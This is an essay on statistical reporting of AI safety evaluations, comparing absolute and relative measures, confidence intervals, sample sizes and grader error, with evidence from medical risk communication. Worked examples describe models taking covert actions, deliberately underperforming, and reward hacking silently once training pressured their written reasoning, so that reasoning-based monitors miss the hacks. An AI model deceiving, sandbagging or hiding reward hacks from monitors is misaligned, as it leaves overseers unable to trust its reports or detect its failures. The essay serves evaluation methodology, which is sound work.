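When a test finds only a few failures, one more or one fewer can change the relative reduction a great deal while barely changing the absolute difference. Suppose the original o3 took covert actions in 130 of 1,000 independent trials, and the trained o3 did so in 4 of 1,000. These counts fit the published rates, but the number of trials is invented. If the trained model's count were five, the reduction would fall from 32.5-fold to 26-fold, and if it were three, the reduction would rise to 43-fold. The absolute difference would stay between 12.5 and 12.7 percentage points.

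### Intervals for each measure

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For an absolute difference, with n0 trials before the change and n1 after it, the usual formulas are

standard error = √[p0 × (1 − p0) / n0 + p1 × (1 − p1) / n1]

interval = (p0 − p1) ± 1.96 × standard error

With the invented counts, the standard error is 1.08 points and the interval runs from 10.5 to 14.7 points.

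For a risk ratio, statisticians calculate the interval on the logarithmic scale and then convert its ends back:

standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √[(1 − p0) / (n0 × p0) + (1 − p1) / (n1 × p1)]

When failures are rare, each term is close to 1 divided by the number of failures, n × p. Here the standard error is √(0.007 + 0.249) = 0.506. The logarithm of 32.5 is 3.48, so the interval runs from 2.49 to 4.47 on the log scale, or a 12-fold to 88-fold reduction. The interval for the odds ratio is calculated the same way, except that the standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts (failures and safe trials in both conditions).

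| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 12.6 points | 10.5 to 14.7 points |
| Fold reduction | 32.5 | 12 to 88 |
| Relative reduction | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| Odds ratio | 0.027 | 0.010 to 0.073 |
| Safe-response ratio | 1.14 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| Number needed to treat | 7.9 | 6.8 to 9.5 |
| Cohen's h | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |

A fold reduction of 12 to 88 and a relative reduction of 92% to 99% are the same result, but the first looks vague and the second looks precise. Which impression is fairer depends on how the result is used. It gives a fairly exact estimate of the share of old failures that the training removed, but not of the share that remains, which could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.3%.

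The original model's 130 covert actions account for 97% of the variance in the difference, while almost all the uncertainty in the fold reduction comes from the trained model's 4. An evaluator who cares about the fold reduction should therefore run any extra trials on the trained model. If that model took 40 covert actions in 10,000 trials, the interval for the fold reduction would narrow to between 23 and 46, but the interval for the difference would still be 10.5 to 14.7 points.

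The number needed to treat has an awkward interval when the difference might be zero. If the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 3 points, the number needed to treat runs from 33 up to infinity, then continues as a number needed to harm from infinity down to 100. The interval for the difference is easier to report.

All these formulas are approximations, and they become less accurate as counts fall. For a single rate, we can use an exact method, by which four failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate between 0.11% and 1.0%.

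### Zero counts

If the trained model had taken no covert actions, the risk ratio would be zero and its logarithm undefined, so the formula would give no interval. A common remedy is to add half a failure and half a safe trial to each condition, which would give a 261-fold reduction. Adding a quarter of each instead would give a 521-fold reduction, so the estimate depends mostly on the number the analyst chose to add.

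A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be. If it is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this limit as 0.57% for a test with 520 prompts, or about one failure in 174. For 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. With no covert actions in 1,000 trials, the limit would be 0.3%, so an evaluator who took the 13% baseline as known could report a reduction of at least 43-fold.

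The simple formula for the difference also fails when both conditions have zero failures. It gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the evaluator had proved the two models identical. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines separate limits for the two rates, gives about −0.7 to 0.7 percentage points for 520 prompts per condition.

When the baseline count is zero, the risk ratio is undefined. In the anti-scheming study, further training on ordinary skills raised o4-mini's deliberate underperformance on one test from 0 of 600 trials to 14 of 600. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.5. Replacing the baseline with the upper limit for 0 of 600 (0.5%) suggests an increase of at least 4.7-fold, ignoring the uncertainty in the later rate.

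How reassuring it is to find no failures depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate. Finding no failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no failures 59% of the time.

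Kaur also concludes that zero failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and gives 520 prompts and a 1% failure rate as an example. The arithmetic is right, but in that example both results favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times on 520 prompts, so even one failure favours the 0.5% rate, by a factor of about seven. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate.

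### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For two separate samples of equal size, the number of trials needed in each condition is approximately

n = 6.18 × [p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

The constant 6.18 is for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and rises to 7.85 for a two-sided test. To detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts per condition, or 4,670 for a two-sided test, which match Kaur's figures. None of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed is that large. The biggest, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, would detect the halving 59% of the time, and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 23% of the time. Kaur assumed the 1% rate rather than measuring it, and the suites do not all test the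 same thing, since one measures needless refusals. At a baseline of 8%, where detecting a halving takes about 430 prompts, half of the suites had enough power.

When failures are rare, detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 37 expected failures in the baseline condition, whatever the rate. That means about 3,700 prompts at 1% but 370,000 at 0.01%. Detecting a fixed drop in percentage points instead takes more prompts as the baseline rate rises towards 50%. A drop of half a point takes 3,679 prompts from a baseline of 1%, and about 124,000 from 50%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which effect matters before choosing the number of prompts, because a test large enough to detect one effect can be far too small to detect another.

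Kaur's calculation treats the two conditions as separate samples, though most evaluators run both models on the same prompts. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' results differ. Suppose the new model fails on half of the prompts that the old one failed on and nowhere else. Five improvements with no new failures are enough for significance in a one-sided test, and about 1,340 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least five. Testing a mitigation that removes old failures without adding new ones therefore takes fewer than 3,679 prompts, and the 2,100-question suite would be large enough. Pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed if the two models fail on unrelated prompts.

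Low power also inflates the significant effects that evaluators find. If the old model fails 5 times on 520 separate prompts, about what a 1% failure rate would produce, the result is significant only if the new model never fails. Even if the true reduction is 50%, any significant result will show a reduction of 100%. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration in research on language models. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons behind past improvements on popular benchmarks had adequate power. A developer that tries ten mitigations on a small test and publishes only the significant results will tend to publish results inflated by chance.

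If graders also count borderline responses as failures, the harm rate rises and the test needs fewer prompts. But the result then describes this broader set of failures, which the mitigation may affect more or less than the severe ones.

### Related prompts

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Test writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and evaluators often sample several responses per prompt, so the outcomes within a group tend to agree. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

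design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Kaur calculates that with groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

If o3's 1,000 hypothetical trials were 10 samples from each of 100 prompts, a correlation of 0.1 between samples from the same prompt would make every standard error 1.38 times as large. The interval for the difference would widen to 9.7–15.5 points, and the interval for the fold reduction to 8–127. At a correlation of 0.45, which one study of harmful prompts found, the 1,000 trials would give only as much precision as 198 independent ones. If both models tend to fail on the same prompts, a paired analysis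 can recover some of the lost precision.

Near-copies among the prompts also weaken a result of zero failures. In the extreme case, 520 prompts consist of 52 groups of ten near-copies, and a model fails on either all or none of the prompts in each group. The test then has only 52 independent trials, so zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.6%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 prompts were independent. In less extreme cases, Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between groups, is more suitable.

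Adaptive attacks make it even easier to overcount trials. When an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial in these formulas.

Claude 2's failure rate in Anthropic's tests may depend on whether failures are counted by prompt or by response. Kaur recounts that the company tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of bad responses, which is closer to what users see, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. If a later model gave one bad response instead of five on each of those four prompts, the share of bad responses would fall by 80%, but the share of flagged prompts would stay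 the same.

### What a grader's mistakes do

More trials narrow an interval, but they do nothing about a grader that makes mistakes. Let T be the share of true failures that the grader catches and F the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Of all trials, a share p are failures, of which it flags T, and a share 1 − p are safe, of which it flags F. The observed rate q is therefore

q = T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (T − F) × p

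If T and F are the same before and after the change, subtracting the two observed rates removes F:

q0 − q1 = (T − F) × (p0 − p1)

The absolute difference shrinks by the factor T − F, whatever the baseline. Dividing the rates does not remove F:

q1 / q0 = [F + (T − F) × p1] / [F + (T − F) × p0]

A grader that catches 90% of failures and flags 2% of safe responses would be good by most standards. On o3's covert actions, it would show a fall from 13.4% to 2.35%. The difference of 12.6 points would appear as 11.1, while the 97% reduction would appear as about 82%, or less than 6-fold instead of 32-fold. After training, the grader would flag roughly 24 trials in 1,000, and 20 of those would be false alarms. Even if the training had eliminated covert actions, the grader would still flag 2% of trials, and the reduction would appear as 85%.

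Separating the two kinds of mistake gives a clearer picture:

| Measure | True value | Grader misses 10% of failures | Grader flags 2% of safe trials | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 12.6 points | 11.3 points | 12.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Relative reduction | 97% | 97% | 84% | 82% |
| Odds ratio | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Safe-response ratio | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
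| Cohen's h | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Missed failures multiply both failure rates by T, so they leave the risk ratio unchanged. False flags don't affect the safe-response ratio, because they multiply both safe shares by 1 − F. Both kinds of error distort the odds ratio, which is the risk ratio divided by the safe-response ratio, although missed failures barely affect it when failures are rare.

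This helps to explain why the anti-scheming study counted only cases with a plainly stated intention to deceive. That rule should have brought F close to zero, but it also lowered T. As a result, the relative reduction stays close to its true value while the absolute difference is understated. Hobbhahn's guess that a looser count might double every rate implies a T of about one half.

False flags distort results most when the behaviour is rare. If training cuts the true rate from 0.05% to 0.01%, the same grader will, on average, flag 2.04% of trials before training and 2.01% after, so an 80% reduction appears to be less than 2%. The expected absolute difference is still 88% of its true size, but random variation in the false flags makes it much harder to detect. Detecting it would take about 2 million trials per condition, compared with 23,000 for a perfect grader.

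On a rating scale, a grader that is equally strict with both models shifts both averages but doesn't change the difference between them. Random errors don't change the difference on average either, but they increase the spread of the scores, which reduces Cohen's d. If the true scores have variance V and the grader's errors have variance E, d is multiplied by √[V / (V + E)]. If E equals V, a d of 0.75 becomes 0.53.

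### Graders whose errors change with the condition

Grading errors that occur at the same rates in both conditions make an effect look smaller, provided the grader does better than chance, while error rates that differ between conditions can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both comply with half of the harmful requests they receive. A grader with 80% accuracy on each system reports compliance rates of 46% and 60%. It must therefore catch 76% of the first system's failures and flag 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer could report an improvement of 14 points, or 23%, between two equally unsafe systems, and the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is the same for both.

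There are good reasons to expect grading errors to differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that was rare in other models and that two graders often mistook for harmful compliance. Other studies found that automated graders favour their own model's writing, and that attack success rates fall as responses get longer, possibly because graders make different mistakes on long responses. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt can also make a model produce confused text, which some graders count as a successful attack. Safety training changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, so grading errors may also differ between the same model before and after training.

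The problem is most serious when the grader relies on what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The behaviour of interest was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which have three different bases:

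| Change over the training run | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | Relative change in the frequency of hacking-related terminology |
| Up 26% | Relative change in features of solutions associated with reward hacking |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently |

The 61% is the fall in the terminology, not in the number of shortcuts, and the 36.4% is the share of hacks that the model did not mention, not a share of all solutions. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number that it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Mentioned hacks would thus have fallen by only 10%, compared with 61% for the terminology. The model may have used fewer such terms per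 hack, or the features of the solutions may overstate the rise. Either way, someone who tracked only the terminology would have seen a large improvement while hacking probably increased.

A monitor that detects only acknowledged hacks would have caught 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end (T in the grading formula). If the true hack rate rose from 10% to 12.6%, the measured rate would fall from 8.9% to 8.0%. The absolute difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio would then all show a decrease when hacking had increased. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change.

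The strict count in the anti-scheming study has the same weakness, since it included only covert actions where the model stated an intention to deceive. Training that made o3 less open about its intentions would have lowered the count without changing its actions. The relative reduction is large enough to limit this concern. If o3's openness had fallen as much as in Google's run, the true reduction would be about 96% instead of 97%. To account for the whole reduction, the share of covert actions with a stated intention would have had to fall about 32-fold.

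### Correcting for grader error

An evaluator who knows T and F can solve the grading formula for the true rate:

p = (q − F) / (T − F)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Applied to the observed 13.4% and 2.35%, it gives back 13% and 0.4%. But T and F are themselves estimates, and a small error in F matters a great deal when the corrected rate is low. With T at 0.9 and a true F of 2%, the results depend on the value of F that the evaluator uses:

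| F used in the correction | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 12.5 points | 93% |
| 2.0% | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 points | 97% |
| 2.5% | 12.5% | −0.2% | 12.7 points | 101% |

Overestimating F, the share of safe responses that the grader wrongly flags, by half a percentage point can give a negative corrected rate and an impossible relative reduction of more than 100%, while barely changing the absolute difference. An error of this size is small for most grader checks. If people re-read 500 safe responses and find that the grader flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for F runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

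When the grader flags few responses, it is safer to have people read all of them. In the o3 example that would mean 134 trials before training and 24 after, which would leave 117 and about 4 confirmed cases and restore the 97% reduction. To find missed failures, people can also read a random sample of the unflagged responses:

estimated rate = confirmed share + unflagged share × share of failures in the sample

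This estimate works even if T and F are unknown or differ between the two conditions, as long as the evaluator samples each condition separately and the people judge the samples correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model and each attack method, and correcting for errors that differ between them.

However, a reviewer who reads a silent reward hack may miss it just as the monitor did, unless the solution itself reveals it. The sample also has to be large, because failures that the grader misses are rare. If people read 200 of the trained o3's unflagged trials and found no covert actions, as many as 1.5% of such trials could still contain one. The true rate after training could then be about 1.8%. If we treat the 13% baseline as exact, the absolute reduction would still be at least 11 points, but the relative reduction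 could be as low as 86%.

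## What readers conclude from each number

Most of the evidence on how people read these measures comes from medicine. Researchers describe the same treatment result in several ways, show each version to a different randomly chosen group, and compare the groups' judgements. A systematic difference between groups therefore comes from the presentation.

### Which figures persuade

A 1992 study by Forrow, Taylor and Arnold found that the way researchers summarise a trial can change which treatments doctors choose. In *Measured enthusiasm*, published the same year, Naylor, Chen and Strauss showed 100 doctors at Toronto teaching hospitals three outcomes of the Helsinki Heart Study, presented as three separate drug trials. Half the doctors saw absolute differences and half saw relative ones, and they rated each drug on an 11-point scale from harmful to very effective. Ratings were higher for the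 relative figures, but never by more than 0.6 points.

The number needed to treat had a much larger effect. Every doctor also read about a drug that prevented one heart attack for every 77 people treated for five years. The drug's rating was 1.8 points lower with this description than when the same data were given as an absolute difference, and 2.3 points lower than when they were given as a relative reduction.

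Patients can react even more strongly. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a study that asked people with high blood pressure whether they would accept treatment. They rarely refused when they saw the benefit as a relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% for an absolute difference, 32% for a number needed to treat and 56% for a patient's own probability of benefiting. The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the absolute difference. The absolute difference also equals the average patient's probability of benefiting, if the treatment never causes the outcome it is meant to prevent. The last three formats should therefore lead to about the same decision.

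None of this proves that the relative figure misleads people, since those who accept treatment might be the ones who want it most. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) tested this possibility by measuring preferences first. The researchers asked 2,978 people to imagine having high cholesterol and to rate how bad it would be to get heart disease, to take a pill every day and to pay $50 a month for it. Each person then saw the benefit of statins in one of six formats, all based on a ten-year risk of 6% and a relative reduction of 30%, or 1.8 percentage points.

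Seventy-four percent of participants who saw the relative reduction chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the other five groups. Those groups saw the absolute difference, the number needed to treat, the event rates, the number of tablets needed to prevent one case, or counts of people.

In every format, people who feared heart disease more and minded the pills less were more likely to choose statins. But the relative figure raised the share choosing them by 20 to 21 percentage points at each level of preference that Carling and colleagues compared. Their model predicts that 66% of people at the lower quartile of preference for treatment would take statins after seeing the relative figure, compared with 63% of people at the upper quartile after seeing an absolute one. The format therefore had a slightly larger effect than the difference in preference between the two quartiles.

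Counting good outcomes instead of bad ones makes a benefit look smaller. ACP Internist's *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a survey mailed to all 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recent hospital patients; 56% of the doctors and 65% of the patients replied. The survey described a hypothetical trial of a new drug against an old one. According to ACP Internist's *Framing risks, benefits perilous for physicians and patients* (2012), some people read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, while others read that 4% died instead of 6%. Survival rates gave the weakest impression of the benefit and the relative reduction in deaths (here a third) gave the strongest, with doctors as biased as patients.

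AI developers use the survival format whenever they publish the share of responses that are safe, so readers may well underrate an improvement like OpenAI's, from 0.985 to 0.995, on requests about non-violent crime.

### Whether readers understand them

The claim that relative figures persuade people is separate from the claim that people misunderstand them, and the evidence for each is different. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* pooled 35 studies with 83 comparisons. The table gives the standardised mean differences with their 95% intervals. A positive value means the first format scored higher.

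| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute difference | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute difference and number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

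The evidence on persuasion is strong. If the ratings were normally distributed, a standardised difference of 0.66 would mean that a random person shown the relative figure had about a 68% chance of being more persuaded than a random person shown the absolute one.

Cochrane's pooled estimate for understanding is almost zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either format. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) hold in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* that relative figures reduce understanding. Their paper is an expert consensus rather than a systematic review, so Cochrane's estimate, which leaves the question open, deserves more weight. Cochrane objects to giving relative figures alone on logical grounds, because they do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

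In *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) tested understanding less directly, by checking whether people respond to the size of a relative reduction. Interviewers asked 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over whether they would take a drug that lowered their risk of a heart attack by a randomly chosen percentage. They also told about half of them the baseline risk, which was that 10 in 1,000 people like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

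| Relative reduction | Deaths prevented per 1,000 people at that baseline | Accepted, baseline given | Accepted, baseline not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 4 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 6 | 63.8% | 56.5% |

When respondents were given the baseline, only 14 percentage points more of them accepted a drug that was six times as effective. Acceptance showed no significant trend with effectiveness when the baseline was left out. Yet 76% of respondents said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, so people's own reports are a poor guide to how well they can use a figure.

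These results don't fit well with the common explanation that people respond more to bigger numbers, because acceptance did not climb steadily from 10% to 60%. Perhaps people only sort numbers into "small" and "substantial". Acceptance was lowest at 10%, and the absolute differences in most of the other experiments were far below that. It also matters that each respondent saw only one percentage, because someone comparing two AI models side by side would probably notice that 60% is more than 10%.

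### The trouble with numbers needed to treat

The number needed to treat was the measure people understood least in Cochrane's comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this is partly because a better treatment has a smaller number, which is easy to read the wrong way round. Trevena and colleagues found strong evidence that "1 in x" figures in general are harder to understand when x changes from one figure to the next, and that people then think the risks are higher.

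The direction of the resulting bias is less certain. Cochrane found that a benefit looks smaller when expressed as a number needed to treat, while Trevena and colleagues warn that the format may make it look larger. Sorensen and colleagues also cite an earlier Danish study of similar design, in which about 80% of people accepted a drug described by its number needed to treat. A smaller share accepted the drug in their own study, whatever the relative reduction. They think small differences in wording may explain the gap.

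AI evaluators can avoid the problem by using the same denominator throughout. For the anti-scheming training, most readers will find 126 and 84 fewer covert actions per 1,000 trials easier to compare than one fewer in every 8 trials and one fewer in every 12.

### Adding the baseline

A reader who has the baseline and the relative reduction can calculate everything else, but may not. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013) gave each of 95 doctors at an Italian hospital one of three descriptions of a drug for high blood pressure, adapted from the study by Forrow and co-authors, and asked them to rate the drug's effectiveness from −3 to 3.

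| Description of the result | Mean rating of effectiveness | Mean willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality fell from 7.8% to 6.3%, a 1.5% reduction | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Mortality fell by 20.3% relative to the control group | 2.07 | 1.73 |
| Mortality fell by 20.3% relative to the control group, where it was 7.8% | 2.24 | 2.06 |

The first and third descriptions contain almost the same information (the two rates imply a reduction of 19.2%, not 20.3%), but their ratings differ by a whole point. Adding the baseline did not reduce the appeal of the relative figure. The groups had only about 30 doctors each, but the 95% interval for the effect of adding the baseline is roughly −0.2 to 0.5 points, so a large correction is unlikely.

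In the Geneva survey, by contrast, people who saw absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together made the most accurate judgements. The difference may be that Marcatto and colleagues left the doctors to work out the absolute effect, while the combined format in Geneva included it. If so, an AI developer that leads with a 97% reduction should print the 12.6-point absolute reduction next to it, so that readers don't have to calculate it from the baseline.

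### Rare but serious harms

Defenders of relative figures reply that absolute ones can make a rare but serious harm look negligible. Moore and colleagues give the example of a drug side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. It will go unnoticed among a few thousand users, but there would be about 20 cases among two million. In a survey of 3,500 adults in Kansas, 90% wanted information on every side effect that occurs in at least one person in 100,000.

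Relative figures draw attention to rare harms, sometimes far too much. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, recount a British warning from 1995 that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. The warning frightened women and was followed by a rise in abortions after unwanted pregnancies. In an experiment reported in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) asked 952 adults in Michigan whether they would recommend a bone drug to a female friend. Fewer would do so after hearing that it raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was larger when they heard the relative risk.

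The evidence that readers dismiss rare harms is weaker. Moore and colleagues report that people overestimate deaths from very rare causes about a hundredfold and underestimate deaths from common ones by nearly a factor of ten. Verbal labels increase the overestimation. European guidelines call a side effect "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, and people who read that label overestimated the frequency at least 400-fold. But these studies tested people's guesses and their interpretation of words, not whether readers dismiss "0.001%" when they see it in a table of results.

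A relative figure is also a poor guide to which rare harm is worse. Moore and colleagues compared painkillers, and two of their estimates show this well:

| Drug and harm | Risk ratio | Extra cases per 1,000 users a year | Extra deaths per 1,000 users a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, stomach or bowel bleeding | 1.9 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| Diclofenac, heart attack | 1.44 | 3.61 | 1.08 |

The bleeding risk has the larger ratio, but the heart attacks cause about five times as many extra deaths because they are more common to begin with and more often fatal. Readers need the number of events and their severity to see this, which is the expected-harm argument for absolute differences. For an AI system with millions of users, a developer could report the expected number of failures per month next to the rate.

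Mixing the two formats is worse than using either alone. In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) argue that health communicators fall short of honesty when they give benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. They cite a US task force that reported that a form of bowel screening reduced the risk of death by 59%, but gave the rate of bowel perforation as about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. Similarly, in the anti-scheming study, OpenAI called o4-mini's improvement roughly 30-fold, while Apollo Research called the model's later, nearly threefold rise a slight degradation, though both organisations also published the rates.

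### How AI developers report their results

None of these experiments tested readers of AI evaluations, who include engineers, journalists and regulators. Cochrane notes that none of the 35 studies in its review involved policy makers, and none measured actual behaviour. The medical findings probably carry over to some extent, since doctors with statistical training did no better than patients. Published misreadings of AI research, such as the news summary that called GPT-4 "64.4% more persuasive" than people, also suggest that expertise in AI does little to protect the eventual reader from such mistakes.

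Developers mix formats. OpenAI gave both rates for the anti-scheming tests and added the 30-fold figure. For live traffic in 2025, it gave only percentage reductions, both for sycophancy and for sensitive conversations. In 2026, its researchers published production rates per 100,000 replies for four successive models, so readers can calculate absolute or relative differences between them. In its account of reward hacking, Google's autumn 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon gave the share of silent hacks at the start and end of training, but only relative changes for hacking terminology and suspicious features of solutions.

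Model reports give counts less often than rates. In a preliminary review of nine model reports and system cards published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no harm that included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were. Without the counts, a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval, and a fall from 1% to 0.5% might be based on two failures or two hundred. The review is too old to describe current practice, and Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately.

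Kaur proposes a 22-item template for reporting tests that found no failures. The items include the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, an upper limit on the failure rate and the strongest claim the test supports. For instance, if a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts in a category where harm might occur once in 10,000 trials, the developer would report an upper limit of 1 in 174, not only that it observed no harmful outputs.

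Kaur argues that laboratories already know most of this and only need to publish it. That is true of the counts, but less clearly true of items such as the success rate of attacks from families that the developer held back from the main test. The template also covers only one model at a time, so a developer comparing two models would need to add the baseline rate and its counts.

### Rules that require both measures

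Medicine has had rules on this for years. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects whenever possible, as *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* explains. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, is more detailed and, according to Alonso-Coello and colleagues, calls for the relative effect, the absolute risk in each group and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, for both benefits and harms. An AI developer could adopt the GRADE version almost unchanged.

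Medical researchers and journalists often don't report both absolute and relative measures. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite an analysis of leading general medical journals in which 68% of trials and cohort studies gave no absolute risks in the abstract, and about half of those gave none anywhere in the article. Another survey found that only 4% of systematic reviews had both kinds of measure in the abstract. Marcatto and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which 83% of media reports on medicines gave the benefit only in relative terms.

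*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a similar review of 344 articles, in which 7% of full texts reported both measures. But those articles were about health inequalities and CONSORT is for randomised trials, so the review is weak evidence about whether researchers follow CONSORT.

These surveys show that published recommendations have not made the practice universal. They don't show whether the recommendations helped, because none compares similar articles from before and after a journal began enforcing the rule. The gap between abstracts and full texts suggests that a rule for AI evaluations should cover the summary and the announcement as well as the tables, since many readers will see only the summary or the announcement.
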